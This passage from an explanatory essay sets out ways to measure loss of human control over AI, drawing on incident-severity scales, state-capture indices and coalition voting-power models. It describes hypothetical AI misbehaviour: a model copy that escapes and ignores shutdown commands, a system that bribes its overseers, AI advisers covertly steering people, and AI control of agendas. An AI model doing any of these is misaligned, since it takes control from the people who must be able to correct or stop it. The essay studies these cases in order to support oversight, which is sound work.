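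These two measures can give different results in practice. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover harmed more than 5,000 other organisations and cost about £1.9 billion, which put it in Category 3 of 5 (Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). An attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit exposed the data of around 64 million people, but Computer Weekly cites it to show that the most talked-about attacks were not always the most damaging to the UK economy. With its cost converted to dollars, the Jaguar Land Rover attack would score about 64 on the formula used by Stix and colleagues, the same as the AI system that copies itself and bribes its overseers.

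The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, require federal agencies to record separately an incident's effect on services, the information lost and *recoverability*. Recovery is "regular" if its timing is predictable with existing resources, "supplemented" if it is predictable with extra resources, and "extended" if it is unpredictable. An incident is "not recoverable" if recovery is impossible, for instance when someone has published sensitive data.

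*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes how CISA combines scores in eight categories into a weighted average between 0 and 100. An average can hide a high score in the category that matters most. With equal weights, for example, an incident that scored 100 for recoverability and 10 in the other seven categories would get about 21.

### A grid with three separate scores

A grid for AI can use separate scores, as the nuclear and cyber scales do, without averaging them. The draft below grades the loss of control itself. Deaths, injuries and costs belong in separate columns, because they are not a reliable guide to how serious the loss of control was.

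| Step | Scope: whose power to direct, stop or refuse has failed? | Duration: how long since the earliest record of the failure? | Reversibility: what would restore that power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody's | Less than an hour | An ordinary command, which works |
| 1 | One person's or organisation's | An hour to a day | Work by their own staff, who can give a date |
| 2 | Two or more organisations' | A day to a week | Outside help, with a date |
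| 3 | That of part of a national government, or of whoever runs an essential service | A week to a year | Nobody responsible can give a date |
| 4 | That of governments in two or more countries | A year or more | Every known method has failed, or no method remains |

A coder can answer each question from a record, such as a shutdown command that had no effect or an email promising a repair by Friday. The third step for duration begins at seven days so that results can be compared with the coup rule. The top step for reversibility is the hardest to justify because nobody can observe that something will never happen, so its condition refers to methods that people have tried. If somebody later finds a method that works, the score comes down.

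The database case scores 1, 0 and 0 if Lemkin was able to stop the agent within an hour. The world in which people are comfortable but powerless would score 4 for scope once two governments had tried and failed to change something, even if nobody had lost money.

A register should publish all three scores rather than combine them. They shouldn't be added because they are *ordinal*, so 3 is worse than 2, but not necessarily by as much as 2 is worse than 1. Nuclear raters take the highest score, but their levels are meant to be about equally serious in all three areas. Here, taking the highest would give an overall 4 to a phone app that one person can't delete for a year, based on duration alone.

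### The escaped copy on day 1 and day 10

Suppose the developer discovers on day 1 that a copy of its model has been running for nine hours on another company's servers. The developer's shutdown command has no effect, and the other company hasn't answered the phone. On day 10 the other company agrees to switch the servers off that afternoon, and a search finds no other copies.

| | Scope | Duration | Reversibility |
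|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1: the developer | 1, and rising | 3: nobody can give a date |
| Day 10 | 1: the developer | 3 | 2: outside help, with a date |

Duration gets worse while reversibility improves, so a single score would hide one change or the other. If the copy used $5,000 of computing time a day and did no other damage, its dollar score would rise from 25 to 32, and it would remain a Deviation throughout. The low score would be most misleading on day 1, when the developer had no idea how to get the model back.

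If investigators had found a second copy on day 10, at a company that could not remove it, scope would have risen to 2 and reversibility would have stayed at 3. Because new evidence can change the scores in either direction, the register should keep each day's scores with the evidence available at the time.

The grid doesn't record how capable the copy was. Gruetzemacher calls a weak system that resists shutdown a "nuisance rogue". A highly capable one that has just escaped is in a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which it still depends on computers that people can identify and switch off. Both would get the same three scores on day 1, but the second is far more urgent. Coders could record which independent safeguards remained, as is done for nuclear near misses. In this case one remained, the server company's off switch, and for nine days nobody knew whether the company would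 use it.

The benefits office would score 0 for scope, because no official has tried to overrule the software and failed. If officials have stopped trying, there is no failed command to record and no starting point for measuring how long the loss has lasted. Gruetzemacher's framework includes this kind of case as "slow capture", in which people depend on AI more each year while their own skills and oversight decline, but it has no measure of how far the process has gone.

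## Measuring capture that has no date

Economists have been trying to measure the slow capture of governments since the late 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, rich businesspeople in several of the new states gained a hold over parliaments and courts. Coup datasets don't record this, because the elected presidents stayed in office. Researchers called it *state capture* and looked for evidence of it in firms' reports, the content of laws and experts' ratings of institutions.

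### Asking firms about bought laws

*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) distinguishes three ways in which firms get what they want from officials. In *administrative corruption*, a firm pays to change how officials apply an existing rule, as when a brewery bribes an inspector to ignore a dirty vat. In *state capture*, it pays to shape the rule itself, as when the brewery bribes legislators to relax the hygiene law. A firm with *influence* shapes the rule without paying officials.

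Their data came from a 1999 survey by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Interviewers met managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 formerly communist countries and asked how far six practices had affected their business:

- the sale of parliamentary votes
- the sale of presidential decrees
- the sale of court decisions in criminal cases
- the sale of court decisions in commercial cases
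- the mishandling of central bank funds
- illicit payments to political parties and election campaigns

*Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture*, a companion paper by Hellman, Jones and colleagues (2000), describes how the researchers turned firms' answers into an index. Firms rated each practice from 1 (no obstacle) to 4 (major obstacle), and a firm counted as affected if it answered 3 or 4. A country's index is the share of affected firms, averaged across the practices.

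That average is easy to misread because it can be the same whether one institution is badly captured or a few firms suffer from every practice. If half of a country's firms suffer from bought decrees and none from the other five practices, the index is about 8%. It is also about 8% if one firm in twelve suffers from all six.

The survey asked firms about harm to their business partly because few would admit to paying bribes. *Capture al Estado, capture al día* (2001), the Spanish version of the main paper, gives another reason. The number of captors is a poor guide to the extent of capture, since one powerful monopoly could capture more of the state than many weaker firms bidding against each other. The same problem arises with AI, because a count would show only one captor even if forty agencies used that company's model to draft their rules.

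The amount spent is also a poor guide to capture. Firms that admitted to paying bribes spent an average of only 2.6% of their bribe money on influencing legislation, compared with 22% on licences and permits.

Answers about harm can be hard to compare across countries, because people in one country may complain more readily than people in another. Hellman and colleagues called this a tendency to "kvetch", and the opposite a tendency to "kvell", or express pride. They tested for both by comparing firms' opinions of the telephone service and the exchange rate with the number of telephone lines and the actual movements of the currency. They found little sign of national bias, but firms that judge telephone service fairly might still exaggerate corruption.

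### What the survey found

The countries fell into a high-capture group and a low-capture group. In the high-capture group, firms that paid to shape the rules grew more than twice as fast as other firms, according to Hellman and Kaufmann, in *State Capture in Transition*, their submission to South Africa's inquiry into state capture. But the business sector as a whole grew at less than half the rate of the low-capture group. The captors gained, and everyone else paid for it. (The causation could partly run the other way, if firms in stagnant economies turn to buying favours because they have few other ways to grow.)

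Many of the captors were new private firms. They paid for influence because, unlike the old state-owned companies, they hadn't inherited it.

Belarus and Uzbekistan were in the low-capture group alongside the most committed reformers. In an article for the IMF (2001), Hellman and Kaufmann explained that these two countries had privatised so little that private firms were, almost by definition, too weak to capture the state. A low score could therefore reflect either reform or the lack of it. They also warned against ranking countries by the index because of statistical error. Most national samples had only 125 to 150 firms, and with 125 firms, a result of 20% on one question has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

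### Reading the laws instead

Researchers can measure capture from the laws themselves instead of from opinions. *Laws for Sale* (Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev, 2005) examined regional laws and regulations in Russia from 1992 to 2000 and recorded which firms received preferential treatment. It counted a region as more captured if the five most favoured firms received a larger share of that treatment. Capture helped firms with political connections, hurt those without them, and reduced small-business growth and the state's capacity to tax. The study found no evidence that capture affected overall growth, which makes it less certain that the large growth gap in the 1999 survey holds generally.

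Lewandowska-Kalina, Kalina and colleagues (2021) analysed every legal act passed in Poland between 1990 and 2011 and judged that 37% aimed to satisfy particular groups. Capture was more likely around local elections and less likely around presidential ones. Because each law has a date, this approach can track changes from year to year. But someone still has to decide which laws serve a particular group improperly. A law that pays for wheelchair ramps benefits a particular group, but few people would call it capture.

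### A worldwide index

The 1999 survey covered one region at one time. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) presents an index for 172 countries from 1996 to 2022 and uses a wider definition, in which powerful people shape the rules for their own benefit at society's expense, whether or not they pay anybody or break a law. The captor can be the head of government. Kaufmann calls this capture *by* the state, as opposed to capture *of* the state, and it would include the loyal-AI case.

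The State Capture Index has three components and 19 variables. Eleven of the variables come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions.

| Component | Variables | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt and captured rule of law | Corruption in the legislature, judiciary, executive and media; lack of high court independence | V-Dem |
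| Captured political access and policy | Political power of the wealthy; disclosure of campaign donations; vote buying; spending on favoured groups; how leaders justify policies and how widely they consult | V-Dem |
| Enabling environment | Voice and accountability; regulatory quality; rule of law; control of corruption | Worldwide Governance Indicators |
| | Shares of income and wealth held by the top 1% and top 0.1% | World Inequality Database |

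Kaufmann averages each variable over three years, rescales it to a range of 0 (low capture) to 100 (high capture), and combines the variables within each of three components. He then converts each component to a percentile rank. The final score is the simple average of the three ranks.

The components have equal weights, but the variables within them do not. Economic inequality makes up half of the third component, so it accounts for about a sixth of the whole index. Judicial corruption accounts for about a fifteenth and vote buying for about a twenty-fourth.

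Kaufmann advises readers to ignore differences smaller than about 5 to 8 points, but many are larger. For 2020 to 2022, the capture ranks of 78 countries differed by at least 10 points from their ranks on a standard measure of corruption. The United States and Chile looked considerably worse on capture than on corruption, while Greece and Slovakia looked better. Between the first and last periods, 61 countries moved by at least 10 points. Hungary and Russia became more captured, and Armenia's score rose sharply before falling again.

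The results for the United States and Chile fit Kaufmann's argument that elites in richer countries can get what they want legally. However, both countries are very unequal, so some of the gap may reflect the inequality data in the index. Including inequality also makes it harder to use the index to test whether inequality leads to capture, a research question Kaufmann suggests.

Percentile ranks cause a different problem because they show only where a country stands relative to others. If researchers rank countries separately in each period, and every government's dependence on AI grows by the same amount, no country's rank will change. An index of human control would need fixed units, such as the share of decisions that officials can still overturn.

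### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose two countries have these scores on Kaufmann's three components, with higher numbers meaning more capture.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | 80 | 40 |
| Political access and policy | 40 | 60 |
| Enabling environment | 30 | 55 |
| Average with equal weights | 50.0 | 51.7 |
| Average if rule of law counts half | 57.5 | 48.8 |

With equal weights, B is slightly more captured. If the first component counts for half and the others for a quarter each, A is clearly more captured, although nothing in either country has changed. The order reverses once the first component's weight passes 36%, only slightly more than the 33% it has under equal weighting.

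Changing the weights also affects whether the difference seems real. The first gap, 1.7 points, is well inside Kaufmann's margin of 5 to 8. The second, 8.7 points (8.75 before rounding), is just outside it. A ministry that wanted to look better than its neighbour could choose weights that make a meaningless gap look real.

Kaufmann accepts that others may want to test different weights, but notes that leaving a variable out matters much more, since that gives it a weight of zero. This applies strongly to AI, because none of the 19 variables records who or what drafted a law. The safest course is to publish the component scores and the range of rankings that reasonable weights produce. A has worse courts, B has worse policymaking, and their overall order depends on which matters more.

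### What captors take over

The original research on state capture focused on how captors shape laws. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) argues that captors also control how officials carry out policy and disable the institutions that could hold them to account, such as courts, auditors and the press. An AI system could end up with a role in all three areas without anyone planning it. A ministry might buy software to draft benefit rules, then use it to assess claims, and later have it sort complaints. Each decision could be sensible, but the software would then be sorting claimants' complaints about rules it had drafted.

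*State Capture*, written by Saunders and Malone for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, lists six indicators meant to give early warning. They chose warning signs because capture is so hard to prove. Captors rarely admit their motives, and their actions can look like ordinary party politics or hard-nosed business. The last column below adapts each indicator to AI.

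| Indicator | Example from Saunders and Malone | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| State action against the public interest | Indonesia set penalties for coal companies so low that breaking the rules was worthwhile | Rules that suit the software better than the people they cover |
| Nepotism | Members of Sri Lanka's Rajapaksa family held several top offices | One developer's models write decisions and also audit them |
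| Close relations with business | South Korean officials retired into jobs in the shipping industry | Officials who buy AI systems later work for the supplier |
| Control over constitutional change | Sri Lankan ruling parties used large majorities to expand presidential power | The system drafts the procedure for replacing it |
| Unlawful or unprincipled action | Sri Lanka's government withheld money for local elections | An office ignores a court ruling because its software can't apply it |
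| Manipulative foreign influence | Tobacco multinationals weakened controls in several Asian countries | A foreign supplier changes a model that a ministry depends on |

Each of these indicators has innocent explanations. For example, a ministry may use one developer's models throughout because they are the best available. The indicators can justify an investigation, but a tally of them would be weak evidence that capture has happened.

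### Dating a decline from small steps

Even a good index doesn't establish when a decline began. V-Dem's researchers use a rule to find and date episodes of *autocratisation*, or movement away from democracy, on their electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. In the standard version, a possible episode starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts as an episode only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends if the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 in total, or if it goes five years without another fall of 0.01.

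The rule could also work at the benefits office. Suppose that each year the office gives officials 400 closed cases with wrong recommendations attached and records the share of errors they catch.

| Year | Share of errors caught | Change in a year | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | | |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
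| 6 | 0.79 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

The episode begins in year 2, but nobody can confirm it until year 6. The office now has a starting point for measuring how long the loss has lasted, which the severity grid could not provide. The rule is better for history than for emergencies, since the office would have been in decline for four years before its records showed it. A manager who wanted an earlier warning could investigate at a total fall of 0.05 and keep 0.10 as the threshold for the official record.

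Using two thresholds helps account for chance. With 400 cases a year, the share of errors caught could easily change by 0.02 by chance, so a single bad year means little. A fall from 0.90 to 0.79 is more than four times the standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The rule can still miss a slow enough decline. If officials' performance fell by 0.009 a year for 20 years, it would drop by 0.18 in total, but no episode would open. Comparing each year's result with a fixed baseline, as well as with the previous year, would catch such a decline.

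### Whether experts can be trusted to see it

Any rule of this kind depends on the scores that go into it. V-Dem's scores rely heavily on expert judgement, and they show democracy declining around the world over the past decade or so. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at indicators that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are in prison, and found little sign of a global decline.

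Little and Meng suggested that experts' standards might have shifted. After years of news about threats to democracy, an expert might give a lower score to a country that hadn't changed. They did not deny that democracy had deteriorated in particular countries, and they acknowledged that their indicators might miss ways in which leaders were undermining it.

V-Dem researchers, including Carl Henrik Knutsen and Kyle Marquardt, replied that objective indicators are also biased, because people choose them and many important changes are hard to count. For example, a president who takes over the main television stations may still lose the next election if the economy collapses. They also tested V-Dem's data for signs that its experts had become generally more pessimistic, and found little evidence of it.

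The reply weakens the claim that experts have drifted, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. When expert scores fall and counts of events stay flat, either the experts are wrong or the decline is in something the counts don't cover. The dispute also matters for Kaufmann's index, which takes two of its three components from V-Dem.

The same argument will arise more sharply over measures of AI control. The benefits office's override rate is objective, but it can hide a loss of independent judgement. Experts might notice that loss, but alarming headlines about AI might also influence their ratings. To reveal any change in their standards, researchers could have them score the same set of invented cases every year. Researchers could also borrow the telephone test from the 1999 survey by asking officials to estimate how often they overrule the software, then comparing their answers with the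 logs before trusting their opinions on anything harder to check.

### Three questions about a rule

The 1999 survey asked firms about the effects of rules that had been bought. A survey about AI would need to split this into three questions, because there may be no buyer.

To determine who drafted a rule, coders can compare the final text with earlier versions and record how much an AI system wrote. They should also record who proposed the options, because an official who wrote every word may have picked from three options that the system supplied.

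Evidence that someone could have refused a new rule would be that they had time to read the draft, had changed or rejected other drafts, and could have left the old rule in force. Their name on an approval form is not enough to show this.

To identify who gained from a rule change, coders can compare the new rule with the old one and list who pays less, receives more or faces fewer checks. The list should include the software's supplier.

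Suppose the benefits office's AI system drafts a rule that closes incomplete claims after 14 days instead of 30, and a manager approves it along with 60 other changes in one afternoon. The manager had the formal authority to refuse the rule but probably couldn't have done so in practice. The ministry gained because it pays fewer claims, and the supplier also gained if its fee depends on how quickly the office closes cases.

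The answers to the three questions shouldn't be averaged. Suppose an AI system drafted 120 of a ministry's 200 new rules, nobody could realistically have refused 80 of the 200, and 60 of the 200 benefited a narrow group. The three shares average 43%, but the minister most needs to know how many rules have all three features, and that could be anywhere from 0 to 60.

### A captor without interests

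Hellman and colleagues' definition of capture requires a payment, but an AI system may shape rules without paying anybody. Officials may adopt its drafts because they are quick to produce, clear and usually good. The older category of *influence* fits this better than capture does. Some standard remedies would therefore achieve little. Even if officials declared every gift and asset, the declarations would not show that an AI system's first draft had persuaded them.

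The assumption that a captor has interests is harder to replace. Saunders and Malone's definition requires public power to serve the captors' private interests. But an AI system may favour one group only because its training data did, and the next version may favour another group or none. Kaufmann illustrates capture with a story about a palace chef who says that "presidents come and go, but the list of dinner guests doesn't change". With AI, the favoured group may change every few months while the government grows more dependent on AI systems. Coders who looked for a group that consistently benefited would find none and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

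In many cases, though, an ordinary captor will be behind the software. A supplier that earns more when a ministry relies on its system has a clear interest, as does the leader in the loyal-AI case. Coders should look for such captors first and record "no identifiable beneficiary" only if they find none.

The survey method also assumes that people know when a captured rule has hurt them. A factory owner in 1999 might have heard which rival bought a decree, but a claimant whose file closes after 14 days cannot know that software proposed the deadline. A survey of claimants would therefore miss the cause. To find it, researchers would need drafts and approval records, which a ministry may refuse to release.

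Captor firms also defended their gains by blocking reform. If an AI system has no interest in keeping its position, there may be no resistance when a minister proposes to stop using it to draft rules, and the loss of control could be easier to reverse than ordinary capture. But officials who no longer know how to draft a rule themselves may resist. A ministry could test this by suspending the system for a month and recording who objects and why.

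## Counting who is needed for a decision

An observer can check whether people could still make a decision without an AI system, even if the system has no interests. One way to do this is with *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), applies the theory to groups that include or rely on AI systems. The report centres on the *decisive coalition*, a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it needs every one of its members to settle the decision.

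Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The *distribution* of decisive coalitions can show which groups settle which decisions. The *size* of the minimal coalitions shows how few members can settle a decision, and their *composition* shows how many of those members are human.

They also describe three ways people can lose power. *Human disenfranchisement* removes people from decisions; Bales uses the word more broadly. *AI enfranchisement* gives AI systems a say in decisions. In *AI agenda control*, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide.

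### A committee with five seats

Suppose a five-member city committee decides by majority vote how to spend a grant. Any three members can decide the outcome, so every group of three is a minimal coalition, and there are (5 × 4 × 3) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 10 such groups. Groups of four or five can too, but they aren't minimal because they could lose a member and still win.

The table shows what happens to the ten minimal coalitions as the city replaces people with AI systems.

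| AI seats | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI seats, people can outvote the AI systems only if all three people agree. With three AI seats, the AI systems can make any decision on their own, and people need at least one AI vote to decide anything. The minimal size is three in every row, so that metric doesn't reflect this change.

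The number of all-human coalitions falls fastest at the start. The first AI seat eliminates six of the ten, although four of the five members are still human. A chart of this number would therefore exaggerate the early loss and understate the final step from one to zero, when people lose their majority.

Size matters more if the city removes two people without replacing them. Any two of the remaining three can then decide. The minimal coalitions are all human, so their composition indicates no loss of human control, but their size has fallen from three to two because two people have lost their votes.

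### Copies that vote together

The table treats the AI systems as separate voters, but two copies of one model might always vote the same way. The *Banzhaf index* shows how much this matters. It is the share of cases in which a voter's switch changes the result, assuming that every combination of the other votes is equally likely. Kaniovski and Leech (2007), in *A Behavioural Power Index*, call each such case a *swing*. With *n* voters, the others can vote yes or no in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so:

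Banzhaf index = swings / 2ⁿ⁻¹

When all five members vote separately, the votes of the other four can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways for each member. Switching one member's vote changes the result if exactly two of the other four vote yes, which happens in six combinations. Each member's index is therefore 6/16, or 0.375, and two AI members together have two fifths of the total power.

If the two AI seats vote as a bloc, they act as one voter with two votes, alongside three people with one vote each. Each of these four voters now faces 2³ = 8 combinations of the others' votes.

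- The bloc's switch changes the result if one or two of the three people vote yes. There are three ways for each to happen, so the bloc has 6 swings out of 8, or 0.75.
- A person's switch changes the result if the other voters cast exactly two yes votes. This happens if the bloc votes yes and the other two people vote no, or the reverse. Each person has 2 swings out of 8, or 0.25.

The four indices add up to 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the bloc has half the power with two fifths of the votes. Its index of 0.75 is the same as the two seats had in total when they were separate. Its share has grown because each person's chance of casting the deciding vote has fallen by a third.

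With three seats, the bloc decides alone. Its index is 1 and each person's is 0. Moon and Boudreaux call this the end state of agency erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The two people on the committee could still be on the winning side most of the time, but only by happening to agree with the bloc. Kaniovski and Leech reject the winning rate as a measure of power for this reason.

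Real voters often fall somewhere between a bloc and full independence. Kaniovski and Leech studied three groups of nine US Supreme Court justices and found that their votes varied about as much as those of 1.5 to 2.2 independent voters would. If the average correlation between two voters is *c*, then *n* voters are equivalent to roughly this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

By this formula, two AI systems whose votes have a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.1 voters. But the result depends heavily on the method. Discover's *Why Those Opinions Don't Add Up* reports that the mathematician Lawrence Sirovich applied information theory to nearly 500 Supreme Court decisions and calculated the equivalent of 4.68 independent justices.

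Correlated votes don't prove that voters are copying each other or share a bias. Justices may agree because the law is clear, and two AI systems may agree because both are right. Shared mistakes are better evidence. If two systems give the same wrong answers to test questions, the city should treat them as close to a single voter, even if they come from different suppliers. The same test could show whether committee members who all read the same AI-written summary have become a bloc.

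### Arrow's theorem and the end state

The committee's choice gets harder with three options. Suppose it can spend the grant on a library, a park or buses, and its members rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Library | Park | Buses |
| Two | Park | Buses | Library |
| One | Buses | Library | Park |

A majority prefers the library to the park (3 to 2), the park to buses (4 to 1), and buses to the library (3 to 2). The group's preferences go in a circle, so there is no clear winner.

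In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting is not the only method with this kind of trouble. When there are three or more options, no way of combining individual rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings the members have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
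- No member is a *dictator*, whose preferences always prevail.

A standard proof works by shrinking decisive coalitions, and the committee illustrates the main step. Four members prefer the park to buses, so suppose the group ranks the park above buses. If the group also ranks the library above buses, it follows only two members' preference. If it doesn't, a consistent ranking must put the library below the park, which again only two members prefer. Either way, two people overrule three. Arrow's conditions imply that a pair who can do this once can do it for any two options. Repeating the step shrinks the pair to one person, the dictator.

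The dictator resembles the end state in the RAND model, but Arrow's theorem does not imply that power will pass to AI. The coalitions shrink from one step of the proof to the next, not over time, and the theorem applied equally to committees before computers existed. Groups avoid a dictator by relaxing one of the other conditions, as the city committee does when it keeps its ten minimal coalitions by accepting an occasional circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most social choice theorists now study such trade-offs instead of treating the theorem as purely bad news.

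Having only one minimal decisive coalition is also a poor warning sign on its own. A jury that must be unanimous has only one such coalition, all twelve jurors, but each juror can block a verdict. In the loyal-AI case, an order might once have needed the head of government and at least one of several willing officials. With obedient AI systems, the head of government alone becomes the single decisive coalition. That coalition is still entirely human, so the loss of control is visible only in the fall in its size from two to one.

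A single decisive coalition isn't necessarily permanent either. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss of control could be hard to reverse: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. These are plausible claims about institutions and skills, but counting coalitions can't establish them. Even a bloc of three is easy to remove if a city council can abolish the committee's AI seats with an ordinary vote.

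A record of who is needed for a decision should also include the rules for changing that requirement. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) models groups that use their voting rule to decide whether to replace it. In one version of the model, only a dictatorship is safe from replacement, and every other rule can lead to one through some series of changes. A group won't necessarily make those changes, but a committee that can vote to add AI seats might, through a series of lawful votes, leave its human members unable to vote the AI members out.

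### Power over the shortlist

Now suppose all five members are human, but an AI system without a vote prepares a shortlist of two projects. The library beats the park, the park beats buses, and buses beat the library. The system can therefore get any of the three projects chosen by deciding which two to list, although the committee still has ten minimal coalitions, all human.

The circular preferences make this especially easy, but they aren't necessary. If all five members ranked the library first, leaving it off the list would still stop them from choosing it. This is the power over agendas that Bachrach and Baratz described. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls it the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

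The coalition model can include this power if coders count proposing an option as part of deciding. If a project needs a place on the AI system's shortlist and then three votes, each minimal coalition to fund it consists of the AI system and three people. No group made up only of people can fund the project, and the minimal size has risen from three to four. Here the increase is a sign that people have lost power, though in other cases a decrease can be.

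The Banzhaf index then gives the AI system about 35% of the power, even though it has no seat. Its refusal to list a project changes the result whenever at least three of the five people would have voted for the project, which happens in 16 of 32 combinations. A person's vote changes the result only if the AI lists the project and exactly two of the other four people vote yes, which happens in 6 of 32. The AI's share is therefore 16 / (16 + 5 × 6), or 16/46.

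This calculation assumes that people can't add projects. If any three members can put a project on the list, the ten all-human coalitions are again enough for a decision, at least formally. To find out whether members use that right, the city could keep the full set of proposals and give the committee the unfiltered list at randomly chosen meetings. If the committee regularly picks projects that the AI would have left out, the shortlist has been changing the committee's decisions.

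### Who decides at the benefits office

Under the benefits office's formal rule, one official decides each claim, so that official is the only minimal coalition. By the RAND metrics, the office is entirely under human control.

Who decides in practice may be different. In the first of the two offices that accepted 95% of recommendations, officials deferred to the AI system on three-quarters of the disputed files, so the system effectively decided most of those.

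The best way to find out who decides is to change the AI's recommendation while keeping the file the same. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this approach in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which reports a trial with 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what). Each analysed an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, with help from Anthropic's coding agent, and recommended whether to expand or end the programme. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of five choices.

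Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four choices about how to do the analysis, compared with 50% expected by chance. Switching the agent's preference changed the probability that they chose a given option by 72 percentage points. Although the expert was formally the only decisive coalition, the coin flip determined most of the method.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much weaker effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The results from Herdağdelen and colleagues give some reason to think that whoever chooses the method largely determines the answer. A benefits office that tested only the final decision could miss influence from the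 software's summary of the evidence.

The trial offered only defensible options, so it doesn't show that experts would follow the agent into a clear mistake. AI advice does sometimes lead people to worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people took AI advice on money or personal problems. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting inferior options raised the odds that people would prefer one roughly five- to eightfold. At least three-quarters of participants still called those advisers helpful.

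Officials' accounts of who made a decision are therefore not enough. In the trial with analysts, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, also concludes that people's own accounts of their reliance on AI are incomplete.

For a sample of files, the benefits office would instead need to record officials' judgements made without seeing the AI's advice, vary that advice at random, and keep the AI's summaries and the final decisions. To avoid harming claimants, it could vary the advice only on invented or closed files. It should also log who can change the software's settings, because a manager who can make the system stricter with one click may have more power over claims than any official who signs them.

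### Setting a minimum number of people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas, such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They want each threshold to reflect the area's requirements for legitimacy and reversibility.

A threshold could protect people's power to *act* without AI or their power to *block* it. People can act without AI if at least one decisive coalition is all human, and they can block AI if every decisive coalition includes a person. In a five-seat committee with simple majority voting, people have both powers if they hold at least three seats and neither if AI systems do. But if the committee needs four votes and AI systems hold two seats, people can block a decision but can't make one without an AI system's vote.

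An army might care most about being able to block decisions, so that no missile launches without human consent. The operators of a power grid also need to be able to act, because a right to refuse new commands is little help if they can't shut down a failing control system. A rule that only requires "a human in every coalition" would meet the army's needs better than the grid operators'.

A minimum of one human may also be too low. In the loyal-AI case, every decisive coalition includes the head of government, who is human, so the minimum is met without stopping the abuse. A better threshold would require several people who can refuse independently and whom the leader cannot replace at once.

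Another weakness is that the benefits office meets any threshold that requires only a person's signature. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that US policymakers are treating human review as a default safeguard, and doubts that it preserves accountability. A useful rule would also set a minimum score on the test with deliberately wrong recommendations, and an office that failed could not count its officials as participants.

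Making people work without AI could lead to worse decisions. IT之家 reports that, in the study of analysts, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes rather than 90. The researchers suggest that the agent should ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for each option. Either change might reduce the agent's influence while keeping most of its benefit. The office could test this by randomising the advice again.

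### Testing whether people could take over again

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberating. This is one of their most practical proposals, because an organisation can do the assessment before anything goes wrong.

A day without the software would show whether officials can still judge claims, but not whether the office could cope for a year. Suppose 40 officials process 1,000 claims a week with AI and 250 without it. Without AI, the office would need 160 officials to keep up, or it would have to let claims wait. If hiring and training the other 120 would take 18 months, reporting that time is more informative than reporting a pass or fail. The severity grid uses the ability to give such a date to separate lower reversibility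 scores from higher ones.

The test also has to check whether the work is correct. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an office could look very productive while losing the skills it would need to take over from the AI.

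Skills are not enough if nobody has the authority to use them. A reversibility test should therefore include a rehearsal in which managers actually withdraw the AI system's access and transfer its decisions to named people. The rehearsal should let the office discover any obstacles before an emergency, such as a contract that forbids these steps or a rule that withdrawal needs the approval of a committee on which AI systems hold three of the five seats.

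## Tracking the slow displacement of people

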